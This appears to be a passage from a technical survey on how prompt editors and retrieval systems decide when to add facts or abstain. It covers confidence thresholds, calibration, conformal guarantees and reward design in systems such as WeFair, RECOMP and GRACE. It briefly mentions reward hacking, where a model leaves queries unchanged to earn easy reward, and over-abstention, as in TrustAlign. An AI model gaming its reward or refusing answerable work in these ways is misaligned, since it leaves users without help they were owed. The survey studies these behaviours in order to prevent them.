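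When a guard uses both a language model and fixed rules, the designer must decide what happens if their results differ. Zhang and colleagues let the rules clear a suggestion the model flagged, but never flag one it accepted. For example, the model might flag "add a hat" because the picture contains no hat, and a rule can correct that known mistake.

Zhang and colleagues also tried rules that worked in both directions. These caught more bad suggestions in targeted tests but tripled the share of excellent suggestions that the system wrongly rejected, so the researchers kept the one-directional version. If that share started at the 0.6% they report for the finished judge, it rose to only about 2%.

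That drawback may be acceptable in a prompt editor. Zhang and colleagues use their judge only in training, where wrongly rejecting good suggestions could teach the model to be too cautious. In a live prompt editor, a false rejection removes one fact from one prompt, while an unsupported fact that gets through may mislead the target model. A rule that clears flagged facts is also riskier there. If it cleared every claim whose names and numbers appeared in the evidence, it would clear the reversed timetable.

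Rules that add rejections still need to be precise. Eminovic and colleagues' fixed rules blocked 196 actions, 125 of them unnecessarily. About half of the unnecessary blocks came from one rule, which rejected any claim about status that the designers had not written a check for. Across six agents, 19.4% of runs had a serious error with neither the rules nor a language model checker, 16.7% with the rules alone and 13.2% with both. The drop from 19.4% to 16.7% could be due to chance.

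The designer must also decide what happens when the judge fails to respond or returns unreadable output. Zhang and colleagues count the suggestion as acceptable in that case, to avoid penalising the model unfairly during training, whereas Indukuri and Agrawal reject the rewrite. Rejection is the better default for a prompt editor, because the user's original prompt can still go to the target model.

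## How is the confidence threshold for adding a fact set?

When a guard scores each drafted fact, the designer has to choose the confidence threshold for adding it. Raising the threshold blocks more unsupported additions but also more supported facts. The right level depends on what the score measures and on how much harm a wrong fact does compared with the benefit of a right one.

### What the score measures

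A threshold can act on several kinds of score, and a wrong fact can score well on any of them.

| Score | What it measures | How a wrong fact can score well |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval similarity | How closely a passage resembles the prompt or the drafted fact | The passage covers the same subject but states something else |
| Token probability | How likely the model was to produce those words | The fact is a common misconception |
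| Stated confidence | The number the model writes when a prompt asks how sure it is | The model overstates its confidence |
| Agreement across samples | How often the model drafts the same fact in repeated runs | The model makes the same mistake every time |
| Support score | How strongly a checker judges that the evidence entails the fact | The evidence is out of date |

Similarity is probably the weakest of these. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) tested it on a set of ChatGPT answers with subtle factual errors, paired with correct answers. At a threshold strict enough to catch about 95% of the wrong answers, it also rejected every correct one, while a random score would have rejected about 95% of them. GPT-4o-mini, judging answers from the same set, rejected only 7% of the correct answers but caught 67% of the wrong ones.

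Entailment classifiers did badly in the same test. One rejected every correct answer, and a combination of two rejected 57%. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, however, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a small entailment classifier did at least as well on claims from short biographies as the confidence stated by much larger language models. The classifier used about a thirtieth of the computation that gpt-oss-20b needs. The two results are compatible, because every score that Chen and colleagues tested rejected many correct claims when the threshold was strict.

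*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that the raw token probabilities of chat models were consistently too high, and that asking the models to state their confidence as a number gave better estimates. The stated numbers can be coarse, though. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026), one model stated only multiples of 0.1, so moving a threshold from 0.81 to 0.89 would have changed nothing. Averaging the numbers from several runs gives finer steps, and Chen and colleagues found that it also improved the results.

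### When is a fact worth adding?

Suppose a right fact improves the answer by *g*, a wrong one worsens it by *h*, and adding nothing leaves it unchanged. If the fact is right with probability *p*, the expected value of adding it is

*p* · *g* − (1 − *p*) · *h*

This is positive when

*p* > *h* / (*g* + *h*)

If *g* is 1 and *h* is 4, the editor should add the fact only when *p* is above 0.8. The threshold depends only on the ratio of *h* to *g*, so it is 0.9 when a wrong fact does nine times as much harm as a right one does good.

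*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same rule for testing language models. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer would earn 1 point and a wrong one would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so the expected score for answering is zero when confidence is exactly *t*.

The rule needs the probability that the fact is right, while a grounding guard estimates whether the evidence supports it. Suppose a guard is 95% sure that the timetable page supports "There are no Sunday sailings", but one page in five is out of date. The fact is then right with a probability of only about 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76, which is below the threshold. (This assumes that unsupported facts are almost always wrong.)

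The rule also assumes that *g* and *h* are known and are the same for every fact. A wrong drug dose does far more harm than a wrong founding date, so a designer might set separate thresholds for different kinds of fact. Target models often adopt plausible errors without flagging them, which is a reason to set *h* well above *g*.

Adding a correct fact may also not help, because the target model already knew it. In *Return or Revise?*, Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues (2026) studied this in a related task, where a system must decide whether to revise a draft answer using retrieved passages. Revising corrected 9.3% to 13.4% of drafts, depending on the retrieval method, and made 3.1% to 3.3% go from correct to incorrect. The correctness of the rest did not change.

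One model was trained to predict whether the draft was correct, and another to predict whether revising would help or harm it. Predicting the revision's effect raised accuracy by 0.23 to 0.68 points more on average, but the difference was statistically significant for only one of the three retrieval methods. That approach still allowed 38% to 46% of the harmful revisions. An editor could likewise predict whether a fact will improve the answer, but the gain over predicting whether it is right may be small.

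### Several facts at once

If an editor adds three facts, each with an independent 0.9 chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is only about 73% (0.9³). For an 80% chance that all three are right, each fact would need about a 0.93 chance.

Facts from the same source are rarely independent. If all three come from one timetable page, they may all be right or all be out of date. The chance that all three are right could then be as high as 90%, and it is at least 70% however their errors overlap.

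If each wrong fact harms the answer independently of the others, the editor can apply the 0.8 threshold to each fact separately. But if a single wrong fact ruins the answer, the threshold should apply to the whole edit.

### Asking the user instead

Some editors could ask the user for the missing fact. Suppose that asking costs *k*, for the delay and annoyance, and that the user always gives the right answer. Asking is then worth *g* − *k*, and adding the drafted fact is better only when

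*p* > 1 − *k* / (*g* + *h*)

With *g* = 1, *h* = 4 and *k* = 0.5, adding is better above 0.9 and asking is better below it.

| Probability that the fact is right | Value of adding it | Value of asking | Value of adding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.60 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |

At 0.85, adding the fact is better than adding nothing, but asking is better still. Under these assumptions, the editor should never output NONE, because a question always gets a useful reply.

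Real users often ignore questions or don't know the answer. If they reply 60% of the time, and the editor adds nothing when they don't, asking is worth 0.6 − 0.5, or 0.1. Adding the fact is then better than asking when confidence is above 0.82. If they reply half the time, asking is worth no more than adding nothing.

The chance of a useful reply also depends on the kind of fact. The user in the ferry example knows which route they mean but not whether there are Sunday sailings, which is what they wanted to find out. An editor should therefore ask about the user's situation and look up facts about the world.

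*PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) builds a similar distinction into a question-answering system that can answer, ask or abstain. The system should ask when the user could supply the missing information, and abstain when nobody in the conversation could. In one example, the law requires two years of service for redundancy pay, and a user with only fourteen months asks whether they are entitled to it without saying how long they have worked for their employer. A standard system states the two-year rule and says yes. The better response is to ask for their length of service.

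Baidya describes the choice as maximizing expected value but gives no numbers for the gains and costs. One version of the system uses cut-offs set by hand:

- If the retrieved passages conflict by more than 0.70, it asks.
- If the best passage scores below 0.35 and the passages contain less than 30% of the question's main words, it abstains.
- If the question's ambiguity score is above 0.45, it asks.
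- Otherwise, a language model judges whether the passages are sufficient.

On 900 test questions, a third of which called for each action, this version chose the right action 38% of the time, compared with 34% for ordinary RAG. It abstained on only 13.3% of the questions where it should have. Baidya then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to make the choice, and that figure rose to 58.1% on a different test set. (The paper's abstract also credits the trained model with a hallucination rate of 33.8%, but the results table gives that figure for the hand-set version.)

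The trained model was still poor at deciding when to ask. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 32.6% for asking, 63.4% for abstaining and 71.2% for answering. Its accuracy was 78.4% on single questions but 25.6% in longer conversations. Baidya attributes the drop largely to a 512-token limit that cut off the earlier turns. Asking may therefore be the best option in theory but still hard to use well.

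An editor that cannot contact the user has to rely on the target model to ask the user questions, but the models Xie and colleagues tested seldom did.

### Is a score of 0.8 really 80%?

The decision rule works only if the score is calibrated, meaning that facts scored 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. A designer can test this by checking a sample of drafted facts by hand and calculating the share that are right in each score range. If only 70% of the facts scored around 0.9 are right, a threshold of 0.9 is too low for a target of 80%.

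A badly calibrated score can still be useful if right facts usually score higher than wrong ones, because the designer can move the threshold. If right and wrong facts get much the same scores, as in Sinha's similarity test, no threshold will separate them. Some scores were never meant as probabilities. GSAR's cut-off of 0.80, for example, applies to a ratio of evidence weights, so it is unrelated to the 0.8 in the decision rule.

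Stated confidence can be far too high on hard questions. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test. GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence averaged 91%, and the average gap between its confidence and accuracy was 84 points. GPT-5-mini's averaged 67%, with a gap of 58 points. Newer models answer more of these questions correctly, but an editor is most likely to need a threshold for facts its model does not know well.

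Training can improve calibration. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes a model that states a confidence *p* with each answer and earns 2*p* − *p*² if the answer is right and −*p*² if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is *q*, the expected reward is

2*pq* − *p*²

This is highest when *p* equals *q*, so exaggerating confidence does not increase it. After this training, most of the model's remaining errors had low stated confidence, so a threshold could catch them.

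### Who applies the threshold?

A designer can write the threshold into the model's instructions or have a program apply it to the score. Wang and colleagues compared the two. Their prompts told the model that it would gain 1 point for a right answer, get 0 for abstaining, and lose a set number of points, from 0.1 to 100, for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide.

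When a program instead applied the rule to their stated confidence, all ten models scored better on the exam at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-mini's penalty-adjusted score rose from −0.54 to −0.09. Even with the rule applied correctly, every model's score was still negative because the stated confidence was too high, so abstaining on every question would have been better.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also separates estimating confidence from applying the threshold. The model outputs a confidence score, and the system abstains if the score is below the chosen threshold, so a designer can change the threshold without retraining the model.

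He et al. showed that a model can learn to follow a threshold in its prompt if training rewards it correctly. Their results with a 4-billion-parameter model show the trade-off between error and coverage (the share of questions the model answers). The last two columns apply the decision rule with *g* = 1.

| Target in the prompt | Questions answered | Right, of those answered | Right, of all | Wrong, of all | Value if *h* = 1 | Value if *h* = 4 |
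|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 68% | 55% | 26% | 0.29 | −0.49 |
| 0.9 | 51% | 81% | 41% | 10% | 0.32 | 0.03 |

These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying averages over eight benchmarks. The stricter target reduced wrong answers by 16 points and right answers by 14. That is barely worthwhile if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, but clearly worthwhile if it does four times as much harm.

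The model reached 81% accuracy when the target was 90%. On SimpleQA Verified, which asks about obscure facts, it fell short of its targets by an average of 38 points. An editor that drafts facts about obscure people or places could fall short by a similar margin.

### Choosing a threshold by trial

Many designers try several thresholds and keep the one that works best. Shim and colleagues set the POaaS thresholds empirically and list this as a limitation, because a more principled method would make the system easier to move to new settings.

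Choosing the threshold by trial and error can leave it poorly determined. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues chose theirs on development data and repeated the training three times for each retrieval method. Accuracy was between 0.98 and 1.53 points higher than when every draft was revised, but the share of drafts revised ranged from 30% to 74%. Many thresholds gave almost the same accuracy, partly because revision often left the answer unchanged. A designer who wants few unnecessary edits should therefore measure how often the editor changes a prompt as well as how accurate the answers are.

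### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal methods choose a threshold that keeps the error rate below a chosen limit, α. Chen and colleagues tested one on RAG answers, a related task. Applied to a prompt editor, it would work like this:

1. Collect a set of *n* calibration prompts, have the editor draft facts for each, score the facts and check them by hand.
2. For each prompt, record the score of its highest-scoring wrong fact. A threshold at that score would have removed every wrong fact from that prompt.
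3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest and use the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.

The editor then adds only facts that score above the threshold. For a new prompt, the chance that every added fact is right is at least 1 − α.

With 50 calibration prompts and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 46th-lowest score. If the new prompt is of the same kind as the calibration prompts, its own highest-scoring wrong fact is equally likely to fall in any of 51 positions among the sorted scores. The chance that it is no higher than the threshold is therefore 46/51, or just over 90%. For α = 0.01, the threshold would be the 51st of 50 scores, which doesn't exist, so the editor would have to add nothing. An α of 0.01 requires at least 99 calibration prompts.

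Unlike a threshold for single facts, this one covers the whole edit, so the designer need not assume that the facts are independent. But a prompt with no added facts counts as a success under the guarantee. If α is 0.1 and the editor outputs NONE for half of all prompts, up to 20% of the edits that add facts could contain a wrong one. The guarantee is also an average over all prompts, so the error rate could be much higher for obscure subjects and lower for familiar ones.

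Sinha's similarity test also used a conformal threshold, with a limit on the share of wrong answers that got through. It nearly met that limit, even though it could not tell right answers from wrong ones. On a different set, where the wrong answers came from other questions, the same method caught 96% of them and rejected no correct answers. Calibrating on such obvious errors would mislead a designer about how well the guard works.

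### When new prompts differ from the calibration prompts

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means the new prompts and drafted facts must come from the same mix as the calibration set. Chen and colleagues broke this condition in two ways.

When a threshold calibrated on GPT-4's claims was applied to claims from smaller open models, the share of answers with no false claims could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. The drop was largest on maths problems. Some entailment scores still met the target with one model, but using them discarded many more correct claims, and the pattern changed with other models. A designer who replaces the editor's drafting model should therefore recalibrate the threshold.

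They also replaced some of the correct claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, and accuracy fell sharply. When a quarter of the claims were false replacements, putting the same proportion in the calibration set brought accuracy back to the target. But the threshold became so strict that far more answers ended up empty. When only 10% of the calibration claims were false replacements, accuracy stayed well below the target, so the designer would need to know in advance roughly how many false claims to expect.

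Another remedy gives more weight to the calibration prompts that most resemble the new ones. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) set the weights using a classifier trained to tell calibration prompts from new ones. This requires a batch of new prompts, but nobody has to check them by hand. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the method met the target more reliably than the standard one when the new prompts covered different subjects from the calibration prompts.

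Weighting by prompt can correct for a change in what people ask, but not for a change in the right answer. If the ferry operator adds a Sunday sailing, the prompt "Is the ferry running tomorrow?" stays the same, but the old calibration examples are now wrong.

### WeFair's cut-off of 0.06

WeFair, the video search rewriter, has a threshold in live use. The model's first output token is a marker that either leaves the query unchanged or begins a rewrite. Ren and colleagues take the probability of the "leave unchanged" marker at this step, *p*, and compare it with a cut-off of 0.06. The relevance score of a video is then

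- *w*₁ · (match with the original query) + *w*₂ · (match with the rewrite), if *p* is 0.06 or less
- the match with the original query alone, if *p* is above 0.06

This low threshold is cautious because it applies to the probability of leaving the query unchanged. A rewrite counts in the ranking only if the model assigns at least 94% of the probability to other options. For example, if the model assigns 0.20 to "leave unchanged" and 0.80 to "rewrite", it will normally produce a rewrite, but the rewrite will not count in the ranking.

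If these probabilities were calibrated, a threshold of 0.94 would imply that a needless rewrite does about 16 times as much harm as a good one does good. Ren and colleagues do not report whether they are calibrated. Training also rewarded the model four times as much for an exact rewrite as for correctly leaving a query alone, which probably lowers the probability of "leave unchanged". A cut-off of 0.06 may therefore be less strict than it appears.

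The cut-off applies only to ranking, so a rewrite that fails it can still add videos to the candidate pool, but those videos are then ranked by how well they match the original query. In live use, WeFair rewrites 42% of queries, but Ren and colleagues do not report how many of those rewrites pass the cut-off or how the results would change without it.

The probability also can't be used to check the rewrite itself, because the model computes it before writing any of the new words. For the query "crepe cake", the supported rewrite "crepe cake eating videos" and the invented "dairy-free crepe cake recipe" would have the same score. A prompt editor could use a similar threshold to decide whether to draft any facts, but it would need a second threshold to check each fact it drafts.

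## How is an editor trained to add nothing?

A confidence threshold acts on facts that the editor has already drafted. Training can teach the editor not to draft such facts if it includes abstain targets, which are examples whose correct output adds nothing. The designer needs a rule for choosing these examples. POaaS and WeFair use different rules, and RECOMP, which does the related task of compressing retrieved documents, uses a third.

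| System | The correct output is nothing when | Weakness of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| RECOMP | the added text makes the target model's output worse | An unsupported sentence that happens to help counts as correct |
| POaaS | no stored fact shares enough key words with the prompt | A fact can share words with the prompt and still be beside the point |
| WeFair | the original query already worked, or the user's context did not support what they typed next | The designer needs records of what many users did |

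### RECOMP: nothing if the answer gets worse

In *RECOMP*, Xu, Shi and Choi (2023) trained a small model to write short summaries of retrieved documents, which the system places before the target model's input. GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries that the small model learned from. For each one, the researchers ran the target model with and without the summary, and replaced the summary with an empty string if it made the output worse. In question answering, "worse" meant that the target model was right without the summary and wrong with it.

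They also trained a version for predicting the next words of Wikipedia articles. GPT-3.5 wrote four summaries for each example, and the training target was empty only if even the best summary made the article's actual next words less probable than they were with no summary.

This rule gave an empty target to 25% of the training examples from Natural Questions, 24% from the Wikipedia task, 16% from TriviaQA and 4% from HotpotQA. The HotpotQA figure is probably low because Xu and colleagues, to save money, wrote summaries there only for questions whose answer was in the retrieved documents. This left out many of the cases where adding nothing would be best.

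Their results suggest how much perfect abstention could be worth. The target model answered 22.0% of Natural Questions correctly with no added text and 37.1% with a GPT-3.5 summary every time. With the better of the two for each question, it would have scored 45.7%. The summaries therefore turned a right answer into a wrong one on 8.6% of all questions, or about 39% of those the model could answer alone. For TriviaQA, the same calculation gives 9.0% of all questions and 18% of those it could answer alone.

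No real editor could choose perfectly, because that requires knowing the correct answer. The trained compressor scored 37.0% on Natural Questions, about the same as adding a GPT-3.5 summary every time, and did somewhat worse on TriviaQA. The compressor is much smaller than GPT-3.5, so any benefit from abstaining may have made up for weaker summaries.

The rule also does not test whether the summary is faithful to the documents. Xu and colleagues read samples of 30 non-empty summaries and judged whether the documents fully supported them.

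| Summaries fully supported by the documents | GPT-3.5 | Trained compressor |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 90% | 80% |
| TriviaQA | 97% | 83% |
| HotpotQA | 74% | 67% |

On the first two datasets, the compressor's summaries contained enough information to answer the question slightly more often than GPT-3.5's, even though they were less faithful. Training on usefulness could produce this pattern, because a summary counts as useful if it leads to the right answer, even when the compressor added that answer from memory. But the samples were small, and the compressor may simply make more mistakes because it is a smaller model.

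The share of abstain targets was a poor guide to how often the trained model would abstain. On the Wikipedia task, 24% of the training targets were empty, but the compressor added nothing to 67% of the test examples. The extra abstentions do not seem to have done harm, since the compressor predicted the text better than the version that always added a GPT-3.5 summary. A designer should still measure how often a trained editor abstains instead of inferring it from the training mix.

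RECOMP's labels also depend on the target model. A summary that helps a weak model may add nothing for a stronger one that can already answer correctly without it. When Xu and colleagues used their question-answering compressors with a different target model, the results were generally worse, and sometimes no better than those of simpler methods. A designer who replaces the target model may therefore need to label the examples again.

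### POaaS: nothing if no stored fact matches

In POaaS, the editor is trained to abstain when a training prompt matches nothing in the collection of facts. Shim and colleagues matched prompts to facts by names, nouns and numbers, and left out facts that looked like answers to benchmark questions.

This method needs no reference answers and no runs of the target model, but word overlap is a rough measure of relevance. The prompt "Is the ferry running tomorrow?" could match "A ferry is a vessel that carries passengers", which would teach the editor to add a useless fact. "Can I take my bike on the boat?" might get NONE even if the collection contained "Bicycles travel free on the ferry", because they share no key words.

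The Fact-Adder cannot search the collection when it edits a real prompt, so it has to predict from the wording whether a match would exist. It might learn a useful habit, such as writing facts about famous names and outputting NONE for obscure ones, or it might rely on a shallow cue, such as whether the prompt contains a capitalised name. Shim and colleagues do not report what share of the training examples had NONE as the target, or test what the model learned from them.

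The Paraphraser was similarly trained to leave some prompts unchanged. A small portion of its training examples were already well-written prompts, for which the correct output was the original text or a special token meaning "no change".

### WeFair: nothing if the context does not support it

Ren and colleagues took their abstain targets from user behavior in WeChat's video search. In the simpler kind, a search counts as successful if the user watched one of the resulting videos for more than ten seconds, and the target is the unchanged query. The label is imperfect, because a rewrite might have found a better video.

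The harder kind comes from searches that failed. The process has several steps:

1. Find two consecutive queries in one session, where the user clicked nothing after the first and watched a video for more than ten seconds after the second.
2. Discard pairs in which the second query adds nothing of substance, has too little in common with the first, or adds words with no match in the user's context. This removes about half of the pairs.
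3. Have three language models vote on whether the second query keeps the purpose of the first and adds useful information.
4. Have three models vote on whether the context justifies the added detail.

A pair that passes both votes becomes a rewrite example, while one that passes only the first gives an abstain target. Another model then checks that the original query is clear and that the context leaves the user's preference uncertain.

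In these harder examples, the rejected detail was what the user wanted, since the user typed it next. Suppose someone searches for "crepe cake" and then for "dairy-free crepe cake", and the only hint of dairy in their history is a video about yoghurt. The training target is still "crepe cake", unchanged. Such examples train the model to add only what the context supports, even when a guess would have been correct, whereas RECOMP's rule would have rewarded that guess.

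Because of step 2, these examples also look supported at first glance, so the model can't learn to reject them just by checking whether the new words appear in the user's history.

WeFair's predecessor, WeWrite, had abstain targets of both kinds. Cheng and colleagues used queries that led to long viewing with no further search, and rewrites that failed a check against the user's context. But WeWrite-2B, trained on the same data as WeFair-2B, was far worse at leaving queries alone (10% against 53%). The training method evidently matters a great deal, even with good abstain targets.

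### WeFair's training, step by step

The training data contains 138,000 rewrite examples, 461,000 leave-unchanged examples and 1.5 million ordinary queries with the context that preceded them. Training has three stages.

The first is supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce a given output. The model begins by predicting users' queries from their earlier activity. It then learns to write a reason before deciding whether to rewrite, using reasons supplied by Gemini-3.1-Pro. Finally, it learns to decide without writing the reason. The last two phases use only a small part of the rewrite and leave-unchanged examples.

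The second stage trains the model on preference pairs, making the better response in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. The model generates 64 responses to each query. When a query needs a rewrite, the better response is the user's own second query, or a rewrite whose top ten results include a video the user went on to watch. The worse response is a rewrite with no such video in its top 100 results. When a query should stay unchanged, the better response is the marker for leaving it alone, and the worse one is a rewrite.

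The third stage is reinforcement learning. The model generates 32 responses to each query, and each response earns a reward:

- 2 for a rewrite that exactly matches the user's own
- 0.5 for correctly leaving the query unchanged
- 0 for anything else

Ren and colleagues tested the stages in different combinations, using the same total amount of training data each time.

| Training of the 2B model | Left alone when needed | Rewrote successfully when needed | Overall accuracy |
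|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 25% | 73% | 55% |
| Supervised and preference pairs | 23% | 76% | 57% |
| Supervised and reinforcement learning | 55% | 79% | 70% |
| All three | 53% | 84% | 73% |

After supervised training, the model rewrote three-quarters of the queries it should have left alone. With neither the written reasons nor the query-prediction phase, it left only 13% of these queries unchanged. Adding the reasons alone raised this to 24%, but adding query prediction alone lowered it to 8%, perhaps because that phase trains the model to always produce a query.

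Training on preference pairs slightly lowered the rate at which the editor left queries alone, even though the preferred output in some pairs was the unchanged query. Reinforcement learning more than doubled that rate. The full method left slightly fewer queries alone than the version without preference pairs, but successfully rewrote more of the others.

### Why leaving a query alone earns less

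Leaving a query unchanged takes a single token, while an exact rewrite requires the model to guess the user's words. Ren and colleagues expected that the model might therefore leave too many queries alone, a form of reward hacking (earning reward without doing the intended task). They set the rewards and the mix of examples to discourage this.

A short calculation shows the effect of the rewards. Let *r* be the chance that a query needs a rewrite, and *m* the chance that the model's rewrite matches the user's exactly if it does. The average reward is 2*rm* for rewriting and 0.5(1 − *r*) for leaving the query alone. Leaving it alone pays better when

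*r* < 1 / (1 + 4*m*)

When WeFair-2B rewrites a query that needs it, the rewrite is an exact match about 28% of the time (*m* = 0.28). At that rate, leaving a query alone has the higher expected reward only if the chance that it needs a rewrite is below 47%. If both rewards were 1, the limit would be 1/(1 + *m*), or 78%. The model would then do better by leaving alone even a query that was 75% likely to need a rewrite, which would lead to over-abstention.

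The size of the rewards has this effect only because Ren and colleagues left out a step of the usual training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO compares each response's reward with the average for its group of 32, and the usual version then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. In WeFair, each query has only one correct output, so each reward is 0 or 2 in some groups and 0 or 0.5 in others. Dividing by the standard deviation would put both kinds of group on the same scale and cancel the difference between the rewards. A designer who copied these rewards but kept the division would lose the benefit.

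These rewards may not suit a prompt editor. An invented rewrite earns 0, the same as failing to rewrite a query that needed it, but in prompt editing the invention is usually worse. A designer could subtract points for wrong additions, but the training system would then have to distinguish a wrong addition from a good one that is worded differently.

### What happens when the reward is looser

Exact matching treats some good rewrites as failures. In a sample of 500 queries, 28.5% of the responses that the strict reward discouraged were acceptable. To loosen the reward, Ren and colleagues tried adding bonuses of up to 0.5 to it. Bonuses for similarity and for watched videos led to many needless rewrites, and bonuses from a trained judge had much the same result.

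| Added bonus | Left alone when needed | Overall accuracy | Encouraged responses that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 70% | 100% |
| Similarity to the user's rewrite | 14% | 47% | 83% |
| Results include a video the user watched | 16% | 46% | 70% |
| Approval by a trained judge | 14% | 49% | 72% |
| Approval by the judge in four out of four tries | 17% | 51% | 64% |

The trained judge's results are the most surprising, because it was meant to accept rewrites that kept the same meaning and reject those that changed the intent. It also scored only queries that needed a rewrite, so it never directly rewarded a needless one. But any bonus for rewriting makes rewriting more attractive in uncertain cases. If the judge approved every acceptable rewrite, the limit in the calculation above would fall from 47% to about 37%. That change seems too small to explain the whole drop. Another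 possible cause is that more than a quarter of the responses the judge's bonus encouraged were wrong, as the last column shows.

Exact matching would be hard to use for training a prompt editor. It is practical for a search query of a few words, but a fact can be stated in many ways, so an editor's draft would almost never match the reference. Exact matching would still work for NONE, but facts would need a looser check, and in WeFair the looser checks led to many more needless edits.

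### What the trained model still gets wrong

The final 2B model rewrote about 3,340 (47%) of the 7,168 test queries that needed no change, and left alone about 690 (6%) of the 12,528 that needed a rewrite. It therefore still edits too much, and training has not made it abstain too often.

Large models that were prompted, but not specially trained, were about as good at leaving alone queries that needed no rewrite, but they also failed to rewrite many more of the queries that needed it. Averaged over the two kinds of query, the share of correct decisions is 74% for WeFair-2B, 65% for Gemini-3.1-Pro and 53% for WeWrite-2B, which is barely above the 50% expected from random decisions.

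Making WeFair larger helped only a little. The share of queries it correctly left alone rose from 49% with 0.8 billion parameters to 55% with 4 billion. A 2-billion-parameter version that reasoned briefly before answering reached 57%, but its overall accuracy was no better.

In production, WeFair leaves 57.74% of queries unchanged, though this figure doesn't show how often it is right to do so. The rate is surprisingly high, because the same model left only about 23% of the test queries unchanged. Part of the reason must be that most test queries needed a rewrite. But the model left only 53% of the test queries that needed no rewrite unchanged, so at that rate it could not reach 57.74% even if no live query needed one. Live queries must therefore be easier to judge than the test queries, many of which were chosen because a rewrite looked plausible. So the test probably overstates how often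 the model rewrites needlessly in daily use.

In a ten-day trial, users who had WeFair rephrased their searches 2.35% less often than users who had WeWrite. Fewer needless rewrites may have contributed, but WeFair also made better rewrites, and the trial added a new way of retrieving videos.

### Is an instruction to say NONE enough?

A designer could skip the training and tell a general-purpose model to output NONE when the evidence contains nothing useful. In *Know Or Not*, Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025) tested a similar instruction in question answering. For each of 331 questions about Singapore government policies and driving rules, they removed the entry that answered it from the reference material. They then gave GPT-4o either all the remaining entries or the five most similar ones. The correct response was always to decline to answer.

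| Instruction | All remaining entries | Five most similar entries |
|---|---|---|
| Cite a fact, or say "no citation" if none is relevant | declined 27% | declined 40% |
| Use only the context, and say "I don't know" if it has no clear answer | declined 49% | declined 61% |

The stricter wording helped, but GPT-4o still answered at least 39% of the questions. Only a quarter to a third of those answers were at least mostly right. With the strict instruction and five entries, it gave a wrong answer to about 26% of all questions. Giving it all the remaining entries made it less likely to decline, perhaps because a longer context contains more text that looks relevant. An editor that relies on an instruction may therefore do better with a few good passages than with many.

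In WeFair's comparison, models much newer than GPT-4o also rewrote roughly 40% to 60% of the queries that they should have left alone. More reasoning did not necessarily help. Qwen3.8-27B left 63% of these queries unchanged when it answered directly, but only 40% when it reasoned first.

The rest of the prompt can also undo the instruction. *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek on questions for which the search had missed the key evidence. The model recognised that the evidence was insufficient in 76% of cases with an ordinary prompt, but in 1% with SuRe, a prompting method that has the model summarise the passages in support of possible answers. Both prompts included an example of declining, but SuRe assumes that the passages contain an answer. A prompt that asks an editor to "write up to three helpful facts" could have the same effect, because it implies that there are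 facts worth adding.

### Training a model to notice missing evidence

GRACE is a method for training question-answering models to notice when the evidence is insufficient. Its abstain targets are easy to make from a dataset that marks the passages needed to answer each question. Zhao and colleagues ran several search tools on each question, then altered the results. For half of the examples, they made sure the necessary passages were present. For the other half, they replaced those passages with others that did not contain the answer.

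They avoided using only random passages for the second half, because the model could then have learned to decline whenever the text was off topic. Real search results are usually on topic even when they lack the answer.

Training again used reinforcement learning. A response earned a reward of 0.5 for following the format and another 1 for correctly deciding whether the evidence was sufficient. If the model correctly judged the evidence sufficient, it could earn more for quoting the right evidence and giving the right answer. As in WeFair, a good answer earned more than a correct abstention. The model could answer from memory after reporting that the evidence was insufficient, but that answer earned nothing extra.

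All results below are for one small model, Qwen3-4B. QASPER contains questions about research papers, and HotpotQA contains questions that require several Wikipedia passages. TrustAlign and ARENA are earlier training methods.

| Training | QASPER: answered correctly | QASPER: noticed missing evidence | HotpotQA: answered correctly | HotpotQA: noticed missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 79% | 42% | 90% | 61% |
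| Supervised, on GRACE's data | 62% | 67% | 84% | 44% |
| GRACE | 74% | 75% | 92% | 66% |
| TrustAlign | 37% | 61% | 11% | 97% |
| ARENA | 74% | 21% | 91% | 39% |

TrustAlign abstained too often on HotpotQA. It detected nearly all the missing evidence but answered only 11% of the answerable questions correctly. An evaluation that measured only abstention would have ranked it first. ARENA abstains too rarely, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to rewards that did not cover missing evidence, so the model always gained by trying to answer.

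Supervised training on GRACE's own examples gave mixed results, and on HotpotQA it made the model worse at noticing missing evidence. Reinforcement learning did better than supervised training on all four reported scores. In WeFair, too, supervised training on abstain targets was not enough. But Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and the HotpotQA test had just 204 questions with missing evidence, so small differences could be due to chance.

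The effect of training also depends on where the model starts. On HotpotQA, an untrained Llama model with 8 billion parameters abstained too much. It detected 89% of the missing evidence but answered only 27% of the answerable questions correctly. Training with GRACE made the model too willing to answer instead, raising correct answers to 89% but lowering detection of missing evidence to 45%.

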